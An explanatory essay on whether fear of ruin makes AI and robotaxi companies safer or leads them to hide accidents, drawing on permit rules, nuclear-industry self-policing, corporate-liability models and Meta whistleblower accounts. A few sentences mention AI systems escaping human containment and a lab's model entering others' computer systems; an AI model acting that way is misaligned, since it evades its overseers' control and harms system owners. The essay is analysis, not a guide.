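# Whether fear of a single catastrophic incident strengthens or distorts safety investment at AI companies

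## How one accident can decide whether a company survives

A single serious accident could close a company that develops self-driving cars or advanced artificial intelligence. Whether that risk makes companies more careful is an open question, best examined through the decisions people make when nothing has gone wrong. For example, an engineer wants another month of testing before a software release, a test driver mentions an odd swerve that hurt nobody, or a manager has to decide whether to keep paying for a second person in the test car. Someone who knows that one bad accident could close the company may choose the cautious option each time, but may also see a good reason not to record the swerve.

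Ruin here means the loss of a whole company or business unit through closure, forced sale or bankruptcy, and a ruinous incident is a single failure that could cause it. Most of the direct evidence comes from robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with no human driver. Uber's self-driving unit disappeared some time after its test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and so did Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, some time after its car dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. No accident has yet ended a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, so predictions of how such a lab would behave under this threat have to rely partly on evidence from robotaxi companies.

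### How robotaxis and AI models reach the public

A robotaxi company in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to use public roads and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. Companies first test with a safety driver, who watches the road and can take over from the software, then test without a driver, and finally offer commercial service. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The passenger permits also come in stages. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company may charge for rides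 in the deployment stage but not in the earlier pilot stage.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has no comparable permit for robotaxi service but does collect crash reports. Since 2021 it has required the companies it names to report certain crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or within the 30 seconds before. Under the current version, described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly. Until June 2025 they had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA explained in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several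 days later. It added that most companies contact it directly right after learning of a noteworthy crash.

The deadline starts when the company learns of the crash. The company must report what it has heard, even if it disputes it, and send an update if more information comes in, but NHTSA does not require it to investigate further. The agency also warns that a manufacturer whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than one whose vehicles do not, because it hears of more. This is mostly a problem with driver-assistance features in private cars, since robotaxis tend to record a great deal. The disclosure lag, which is the time from an incident to the notice given to those affected, therefore consists of the time to detect the incident and the time to report it, and a federal deadline like this one shortens only the time to report. It also means that a company can conceal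 an incident, by withholding or delaying facts about it, without lying, either by leaving something out or by not looking.

Frontier labs also release their products in stages, though mostly by their own choice. A lab trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and often uses it internally to write code or run experiments before customers can use it. Harm can begin at any of these stages. A model under test with internet access can damage someone else's computer systems months before the public hears of it, much as a test car with no passengers can hit a pedestrian.

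### From an accident to the end of a company

An accident can stop a robotaxi business most quickly by leading regulators to withdraw its permits. When the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company automatically loses the right to carry passengers, and there has been no clear procedure for getting it back. In CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed that staff restore the passenger permit once the company has its DMV permit back and shows that it has resolved the problem. In comments on the subject, Zoox, a robotaxi developer, wanted staff to be able to lift suspensions that arose from isolated incidents and the commissioners to judge systemic problems. The California Airports Council opposed restoring a pilot permit at all where the suspension involved alleged misleading of customers or the commission, an approach under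 which a company could recover more easily from a crash than from giving a false account of one.

However, a company can survive an adverse permit decision. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported two incidents behind the order. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. This was the company's second freeway halt in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets, where the order did not apply. But it kept its service on city streets, and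 it may continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. It treated Cruise much more harshly in 2023, taking away its authority to run driverless rides, and CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists a Cruise passenger permit as suspended.

Lawsuits work more slowly. Victims can claim compensation, shareholders can sue over what executives told them, and the legal process can force a company to hand over internal messages that do more damage than the original claim. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. It is "judgment-proof" for any damages beyond that amount, so those damages give it no reason to be careful.

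Customers can leave on the day of an accident, since a passenger needs only to open another app and a business that buys access to an AI model can often switch suppliers. A company can also lose goodwill without a catastrophe. A former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, thought that the many blocked streets and confused encounters with fire crews had already soured San Francisco's opinion of self-driving cars. She worried that the death of one patient whose ambulance could not get past a stopped car might turn irritation into rejection.

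A company can also lose its funding after an accident. Robotaxi developers have typically spent far more than they earned for years, relying on money from a parent company or investors. An accident can end such a business without bankrupting it if the funders decide that next year's budget would do more good elsewhere. General Motors made that decision about Cruise in December 2024. Of the ways an accident can end a company, the loss of funding is probably the hardest to judge afterwards, because a parent company that was already tired of the losses may have welcomed a reason to stop.

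Finally, an accident can lead to new rules for the whole industry. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies in general to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on new safety requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. A careful company can therefore face new rules because of a careless rival's mistakes, which gives it an interest in the rival's conduct but also slightly reduces the benefit it gets from its own care.

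These routes reinforce one another. A company whose permit is suspended loses its fare revenue and needs more money from its funders just when they have the most reason to doubt it.

### What safety costs, and how a company learns

A company invests in safety when it spends money, assigns staff, takes time to test or postpones deployment to make harm less likely or less severe. Postponing deployment is often the largest of these investments and the easiest to overlook, because it doesn't appear in any safety department's budget.

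In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the engineer Steven Shladover used federal statistics to estimate that American drivers have an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours of driving and a fatal one about once in 3.6 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night would take about 25 days to log 61,000 hours and about four years to log 3.6 million, the time in which human drivers would average just one fatal crash. California's legal minimum of 50,000 test miles takes only 2,000 hours at 25 miles an hour, so a company that meets it learns very little about how often its cars will kill someone. A company that insisted on finding out by driving alone would spend years paying its engineers and taking no fares while a competitor signed up its riders. Developers use simulation and safety cases to close some of the gap, but they still need a good deal of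 judgement to decide when to stop testing. A lab that holds back a finished model for two months while a rival releases one faces the same kind of commercial cost. The former NHTSA adviser expects that, without regulation and clear standards, vehicle companies will cut corners to reach the market.

The worst accidents are rare, so a company has to learn mainly from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a nurse might pick up the wrong vial, read the label and put it back. If she doesn't mention it, the hospital won't learn that two of its vials look alike.

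Waymo's trouble with school buses is a near miss on a larger scale. Its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. No child was hit, and the company's recall filing of December 2025 listed no collisions. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said its corrected software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also reported that regulators doubted whether the fix had worked. Since there was no crash, the federal crash-reporting order would not have revealed these events. Shladover wanted companies to report every near miss as well as every crash. California has partly done this by collecting data on hard braking,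 system failures and immobilised cars. Since July 2026, police there can also send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains.

Whether near misses reach anyone who can act on them depends on safety culture, the way an organisation treats hazards in practice: who may stop work, what people report and what managers reward. If a junior cook in a busy restaurant kitchen says the fish smells wrong, the chef can throw it away and thank him, or serve it and give him worse shifts the following week. The other cooks will notice the chef's response, which matters more than any hygiene posters on the wall.

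### What "fear" refers to

People who argue about fear of ruin often mean different things by it. One meaning is the actual size of the threat, which depends on how likely a serious accident is and how likely it is to put the company out of business. Nobody can measure this well for a new technology, and the figures on driving hours suggest why. A new fleet with no deaths may be safe, or it may not have driven far enough to have had a fatal accident.

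Executives can misjudge how much an accident threatens their company. A few years without a serious accident can persuade them that the danger has passed, even though the company's fleet and its exposure have both tripled. They can also overestimate the threat if they blame a crash for the closure of a competitor that was already running out of money. A new fine or stricter permit rule changes what a company does before an accident only if its executives know about it and think it might apply to them.

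Staff may also fear what happens to people who report bad news, and this fear can work against the other two. A chief executive who sincerely believes that one mistake could kill the company, and says so at every staff meeting, may hear about fewer mistakes as a result. The test driver with the odd swerve to report is wondering whether he will still have a job if he delays the launch, not whether the company will survive. Fear among a company's leaders can therefore leave them badly informed, and a finding that "fearful" companies behave well or badly means little until we know who was afraid and of what.

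### Three views

One view is that fear of ruin makes companies safer, because owners who stand to lose everything in an accident will pay to prevent it. A second is that fear leads companies to hide failures and mislead people, because a company suffers when others learn of a failure, and controlling what they learn is often cheaper than removing the hazard. A third is that the threat of ruin is too small to protect the public, because a company can lose no more than it has, while the harm to people who are neither its customers nor its investors may be many times greater.

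People who think fear of a catastrophe strengthens safety investment and those who think it distorts it disagree about whether more worried executives would spend extra money on testing and delay releases, or spend it on lawyers and public relations. They also disagree about what brings a company down. If regulators forgive an accident that the company reports before anyone else finds it, and punish one it hid, an executive who fears ruin has good reason to be open. But if the news alone would drive off customers and funders, she may think silence is worth the risk, particularly if she doubts that anyone would find out.

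The third view depends on how much of the damage the company would bear and how much it still has to lose. Even an honest and well-informed company might invest too little in safety if it would bear only part of the damage. A rich parent company with other businesses and a start-up with three months of cash may face the same accident, but a missed launch could also end the start-up, so its managers may reasonably conclude that caution will not save them.

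## The view that fear of ruin makes companies safer

This view rests on self-interest, so it can apply even to an owner who does not care about the people an accident might hurt. Economists who study reputation have worked out when self-interest is strong enough to keep a company honest. The American nuclear industry is an example of how companies may act when they believe that any one of them could ruin the rest.

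### Future profits as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a company would keep a promise about quality if no court could enforce it. They assumed that its managers did not value honesty for its own sake, that customers could not judge the product before buying it, and that every customer would hear about it if the company cheated any of them. A company that cheated would therefore lose all its future sales.

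Even that threat fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. Future sales would then bring no profit, so the company would lose nothing by giving them up and could gain by selling shoddy goods once at the full price. Klein and Leffler found that a company keeps its promise only if its margins on all future sales, discounted to today's money, exceed the one-time gain from cheating. For example, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, a margin of $10 million a year is worth $200 million today, so the company stays honest unless cheating would bring in more than that. Klein and Leffler compared this future income to collateral and called it "an explicit hostage". Money that a company can't get back if it closes, such as what it spent on advertising or on a carpet cut to fit one shop, adds to that collateral.

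Safety is also hard to judge before buying, since a passenger can't inspect a robotaxi's braking software. People who buy a bad product usually find out soon after they start using it, but a robotaxi company that cuts its testing may operate for years before its cars hurt anyone. It keeps the savings in the meantime, so it needs more future profit at stake to make care worthwhile. For robotaxi developers that still lose money, the profit at stake is what investors expect them to make one day.

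### How much an owner would spend

A basic model shows how the size of the threat affects spending. Let x be what the company spends on safety, V the value it would lose in a ruinous accident, and p0 the chance of such an accident if it spends nothing. Spending reduces the chance to

p(x) = p0 · e^(−x/k)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k measures how expensive safety is. Each additional k dollars removes about 63 per cent of the remaining chance, so the first few million dollars reduce it more than the last few.

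An owner who cares only about money will minimise x + p(x)V, the sum of the safety bill and the expected loss from an accident. He should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when p(x)V/k = 1. The best amount to spend is therefore

x = k · ln(p0V/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and the chance of ruin that remains is k/V.

Suppose that p0 is 20 per cent, k is $50 million and V is $10 billion. These figures are invented. With no safety spending, the expected loss is $2 billion. The owner does best to spend about $184 million, which cuts the chance of ruin to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to $50 million. The table varies only V, the company's value.

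| Value lost in ruin (V) | Safety spending (x) | Chance of ruin that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $0 | 20% |
| $1 billion | $69 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $184 million | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | $300 million | 0.05% |

In the model, a company with ten times as much to lose as another spends only $115 million more on safety, but its chance of ruin is a tenth as high. A company worth $250 million or less spends nothing, because its first dollar of safety spending would reduce its expected losses by a dollar at most. If the model is roughly right, a large and profitable company should be much safer than a small one with the same technology, and anything that raises the cost of ruin should make it safer still.

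The model leaves out harm to the public, the possibility that the owner might hide an accident instead of preventing it, and competitors who could gain customers while he tests. It also assumes he knows p0 and k exactly.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, is the best-known account of how the industry responded. It describes appalling safety practices before the accident, when each electricity company largely kept to itself. Afterwards, executives concluded that a badly run plant anywhere in the country could turn the public and the government against all of them. They already had reason to worry about the industry's future. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear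 Power Industry*, counted 237 plants that utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 that they cancelled, at a cost of billions.

A shared threat gives utilities a reason to inspect their rivals. Suppose that 26 utilities each have a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that any such accident would close them all. A utility that made its own plants perfectly safe would still face a chance of almost 12 per cent that another utility's accident would close it, so it would do better to spend some of its money on making the others safer. However, each utility is also tempted to be careless, because the others bear part of the losses from its mistakes. Klein and Leffler noted the same problem in markets where customers can't tell one producer from another.

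In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants and is separate from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its chairman, William Lee, explained the decision to the NRC three months later. He said that the industry had wrongly equated safety with obeying regulations, and added, "We now clearly understand our interdependence one with the other" (NRC, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). INPO started with a budget of $11 million for 1980 and had 36 staff when Lee spoke, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

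*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) described how the system worked three decades later, when INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site examining maintenance, training and safety culture and watching operators handle simulated emergencies. About a third of the team worked permanently for INPO, and the rest were on loan from the industry and took ideas back to their own plants. INPO shared useful lessons with every utility without naming the site they came from.

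Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out all the grades. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a plant with a 5 had to shut down. At dinner INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former nuclear executive likened to an Academy Award.

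The grades also affected insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, covers damage to their plants and lost output, and it charged the plants with the best INPO grades less. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its cover, and none had left. Dubin and Rothwell concluded in *Preparing for the Improbable* that premiums based on each reactor's riskiness would produce more safety than equal payments from every owner. They also pointed out that the owner of Three Mile Island may have lost more than the public did, the situation in which an owner's self-interest best protects other people. At Chernobyl in 1986, by contrast, the damage outside the plant was enormous.

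### What changed at the plants

According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Ellis, who then ran INPO, told the oil-spill commission in 2010 that the typical American reactor was producing about 91 per cent of its maximum output, up from 63 per cent in the 1980s. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Ellis also said that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to close plants, or delay starting them, until they fixed particular safety problems.

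INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but the figures can't show how much. Every American nuclear utility belonged to it, so there were no similar plants outside it for comparison. The government also tightened its rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements with whatever safety culture the industry had, because their members learned enough engineering and law to find faults in particular plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but reports an argument that this depends on a constant threat of stricter government rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

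The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how long a utility could resist its peers. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984 INPO warned the utility's chief executive that the plant's performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate found the utility's managers so defensive that he wrote them a special letter. The plant kept running for another 15 months, until the NRC ordered it to close on 31 March 1987 after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Interviewees told the utility's own investigators about video games in the control room and an occasion when everyone there was asleep. The utility at first refused to show INPO the interview records.

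INPO then helped force out several of the utility's top executives by harshly criticising their management. *Changing Business as Usual* reasonably treats this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power. But INPO's private warnings had not changed the plant, and the reactors stopped only when the government ordered it.

From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the others over the same period. She found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that profit-seeking owners would neglect it. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*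 (2014), she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. She argued that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

This is good evidence that owners take more care when they have more to lose, but it does not isolate fear of ruin. A reactor in a competitive market can lose income whenever it stops unexpectedly, and its managers see that loss within days, so the reactors may have become safer because of small, frequent losses. INPO's grades worked in a similar way, since a chief executive whose plant got a bad grade could expect to face his peers about it every year, though he would probably never see a meltdown. Fear of ruin helped persuade the utilities to create INPO, but embarrassment and insurance premiums probably did more to change what managers did from week to week.

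### The people who have to be afraid

Fear of ruin can't make a company safer if its executives don't see the danger. If executives in the basic model think p0 is 2 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, they spend $69 million instead of $184 million. They believe they have cut the chance of ruin to 0.5 per cent, but it is actually 5 per cent.

BP made this kind of mistake, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. It reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, but in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as preventing slips and sprains, rather than process safety, which includes maintaining the equipment that might explode. An executive who feared a disaster could have read BP's injury figures and still thought the company was becoming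 safer.

The view also depends on the company expecting to stay in business. Klein and Leffler showed that the bond fails completely if everyone knows when a company will stop trading. In its last year, the company has no later sales to lose and so no reason to be honest, and customers stop trusting it. The year before then becomes effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The bond can still work if the closing date is uncertain, but a company that may run out of money within months has little future income to protect. Hausman noted that America's reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable, which would leave their owners with less to lose from an accident.

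The people who decide on safety spending must also share in the loss. Suppose a manager's bonus this year reflects every dollar of safety spending, but he counts only a tenth of the loss from ruin because he expects to have moved on by then. In the basic model, he treats a $10 billion company as if it were worth $1 billion and leaves a 5 per cent chance of ruin instead of 0.5 per cent. Frontier labs may do better if their founders keep control and expect to stay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the share-sale filing of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that its founders will largely run it indefinitely. He also reported that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand, so it has plenty to lose.

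Labs do tell investors about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic used the same filing to warn that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and to list the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a business risk. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

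Labs' product decisions are more informative, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had limited the release of its Astra model. A senior OpenAI employee had also written that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was probably only the beginning of AI systems escaping human containment. If the view is right, a worried company would behave this way. But Anthropic, which was closer to going public, was telling customers that its new models would trigger safeguards less often, with 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. This may not have been a retreat from safety, because better-targeted safeguards could interrupt fewer harmless questions without making the models more dangerous. Still, two labs with a great deal to lose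 were emphasising different things to the public in the same week.

Frontier labs would also find it harder than the utilities to police one another. Ellis attributed INPO's success partly to the fact that the utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other, conditions that few other industries share. Labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve its own AI. The leaders of such a company may fear an accident and still think they are more likely to lose the business by falling behind.

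## The view that fear of ruin leads companies to hide and misdirect

People who think fear distorts safety investment argue that a bigger threat makes an owner more tempted to keep accidents quiet, avoid learning about hazards, or focus on preventing the accidents that would cost him most while neglecting others that do more harm. In the basic model, the owner has none of these options and can protect his company only by preventing accidents.

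### When hiding pays

Suppose a robotaxi has injured someone and only the company knows that its software was at fault. Let D be what the company would lose by disclosing the fault, F what it would lose in total if it hid the fault and someone found out, and q the chance of that discovery. A company that cares only about money compares a certain loss of D with an expected loss of qF, and hides the fault when

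qF < D

If disclosure costs a company $1 billion (D) and being caught hiding costs it $10 billion (F), hiding is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, hiding costs an average of $500 million, half the cost of disclosure.

The government can make hiding less attractive by raising F. If it doubles F to $20 billion, hiding pays only when the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. But this works only while the company has more to lose. Suppose the company is worth $10 billion and the news alone would destroy it. D and F are then both $10 billion, and hiding pays unless discovery is certain. A heavier fine changes nothing, because the company cannot lose more than the $10 billion it is worth. Even if an executive thinks discovery is 90 per cent likely, staying silent gives him a one in ten chance of saving the company, which he would lose by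 disclosing.

There is some evidence that companies reason this way. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen said that outside lawyers often advise companies not to report their own crimes, because the government is unlikely to detect them.

The chance of discovery also grows with time and with the number of people who know. If five employees know about the software fault, and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of discovery is about 5 per cent in the first year and 22 per cent over five years. In the first example, a company that looks five years ahead should therefore disclose the fault. An executive who expects to leave within two years may prefer to keep quiet, because the chance of discovery in that time is just under 10 per cent.

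A company that expects to hide its accidents also has less reason to prevent them. If the owner of the $10 billion company in the basic model plans to hide any accident and expects a 5 per cent chance of discovery, an accident costs him only $500 million on average. His best choice is then to spend about $35 million on safety instead of $184 million, which raises the chance of an accident from 0.5 per cent to 10 per cent. This applies only to accidents he can hide. A fatal crash on a public street is hard to hide, though a company may still be able to hide what caused it.

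One remedy is to reduce the penalty for companies that report their own accidents. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses such a scheme, in which people who report their harmful acts pay a smaller penalty for certain instead of risking a larger one. In the example with a 5 per cent chance of discovery and an F of $10 billion, a penalty just under $500 million makes reporting cheaper, on average, than hiding. The company still expects an accident to cost it about $500 million, so the discount hardly weakens its reason to be careful. The government saves the cost of finding the accident, and the company avoids the risk of losing $10 billion.

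However, the government sets only part of D. If the news would drive away customers and cost the company $1 billion, disclosure would still be twice as expensive as silence even if the government waived its whole penalty. To make disclosure cheaper than silence, the government would have to raise q above 10 per cent by discovering more hidden accidents.

### Why a company might avoid looking

A company can also protect itself by not finding out about its employees' crimes. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, examined the American rule that a company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, however hard it tried to stop them. She argued that this rule could discourage companies from detecting and reporting crime.

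In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) gave the example of a brokerage that records its brokers' phone calls. The recordings lower the company's expected fines by deterring some fraud, but raise them by helping the government prove the fraud that still happens. Suppose five employees break the rules without monitoring, and the government has a one-in-five chance of catching each. The company can expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the rules, but the government has a one-in-two chance of catching each, so the company can expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. It will choose not to monitor, and a larger fine would increase the difference in expected fines.

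This result depends on the numbers. In another version of the example, monitoring reduces the offenders to two, and each has a one in three chance of being caught. The company can then expect to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one, so it will monitor if the fine is large enough for the saving to exceed the cost of monitoring.

Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing but thought much the same reasoning applied to accidents. A robotaxi developer that records every odd swerve can fix faults before they kill someone, but the same records could show a jury that its managers knew about the faults. The temptation to keep no records is probably weak when the company would obviously be responsible anyway, as when its car hits a pedestrian in daylight. It is probably much stronger for harms that outsiders could trace only through the company's records, such as a lab's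 model quietly entering someone else's computer system.

Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that the threat of closure adds a difficulty that ordinary fines do not. Their leading example was Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that went out of business after a jury convicted it in 2002 of destroying documents about its client Enron. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

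Hamdani and Klement imagined a company with assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will commit an offence unless monitoring prevents it. Moderate monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of preventing each offence, and extensive monitoring has a 50 per cent chance. The government detects every offence. They compared how much extensive monitoring would save the company under different penalties.

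| Penalty | Expected loss with moderate monitoring | Expected loss with extensive monitoring | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure after any offence | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| Fine of 50 for each offence | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Closure only if both employees offend | 64 | 25 | 39 |

If the extra monitoring costs 25, the company pays for it when it faces fines, but not when a single offence would close it. A company can close only once, so preventing one of two offences saves it nothing if the other still happens.

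Hamdani and Klement accepted that the threat of closure sometimes works well. If their example is changed so that extensive monitoring prevents 90 per cent of offences, monitoring saves the company 77 under the threat of closure and 70 under fines. In this example, closure is the stronger incentive once extensive monitoring prevents more than 80 per cent of offences. Fear of ruin should therefore encourage monitoring in a company that can realistically avoid every serious accident, and discourage it in one that expects an accident whatever it does. A company with a few test cars may be able to avoid every serious accident, but it could come to expect one as its fleet grows.

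### Meta's research on virtual reality

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of suppressing research on harm to users of its virtual reality headsets, including children. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had tightened its control of research after the former employee Frances Haugen told Congress in autumn 2021 about its products' effects on teenagers' mental health. According to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), researchers on sensitive subjects then needed a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage.

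His early studies found that 44 per cent of headset users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim ignorance, and that it told him to erase evidence of sexual demands made to children in Germany. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported the six researchers' claim that the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

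Meta rejected the accusations and denied that its lawyers edited results. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the accusations relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). She said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since early 2022. According to TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*, she also said that privacy law required Meta to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and that the company had no general ban on research about them.

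In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) replied that the researchers had not interviewed children under 13 or collected details that could identify them. He said the child's mother had also consented in the disputed German interview. He added that lawyers had edited almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosures, and that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The number of studies is weak evidence in any case, because a study that omits awkward questions still counts towards the total.

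The whistleblowers supported their account with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, so it deserves to be taken seriously even though Meta disputes it. But it is weaker evidence about the role of fear, because Sattizahn blamed much of what he saw on Meta's desire to get people to use its products more. He said Facebook's product teams had rejected simple safety features, such as making it harder to message strangers, because people might use the service less. A company with those priorities might neglect safety research even without such fear.

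Anneke Buffone, who studied addiction and the protection of young people at Meta, also said that critical questions became harder to ask after Haugen's leak. She was interviewed by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie in *Wir durften die entscheidenden Fragen nicht stellen* (2026). Together the two accounts suggest that Meta began to treat further research as a danger to itself once the public had seen some of its research. But this was fear of scandal and lawsuits, and Meta was nowhere near ruin in 2021.

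Meta later faced a potentially ruinous federal trial over whether it had designed its platforms to addict children. The trial could have cost it up to $1.4 trillion, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*. Meta settled with the states in August 2026 for about 1 per cent of that sum, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A former researcher's testimony about erased evidence formed part of the American case against Meta over young users, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta mandou apagar evidências sobre abuso sexual infantil, diz ex-funcionário* (2026). Executives at other companies might conclude that they should never erase research, or that they should not commission it at all.

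### Harms that nobody traces to the company

Fear of ruin can also affect which hazards a company works on. Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $20 million of harm to its victims and cost the company $1 billion in lost business. Its product also does $100 million of harm every year, but this is spread so thinly over a million people that hardly anyone complains, and it costs the company only $1 million. The company has one safety team, which could halve either problem.

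In this invented example, the team saves the company an average of $10 million a year and the public $200,000 if it works on preventing the accident. If it works on the slow harm instead, it saves the company $500,000 and the public $50 million. A company that follows its own interest will assign the team to the accident, and will be even less willing to move it if the accident could cost the company $10 billion instead of $1 billion. Executives could therefore respond sensibly to a real threat and still spend their safety money on work that does the public little good.

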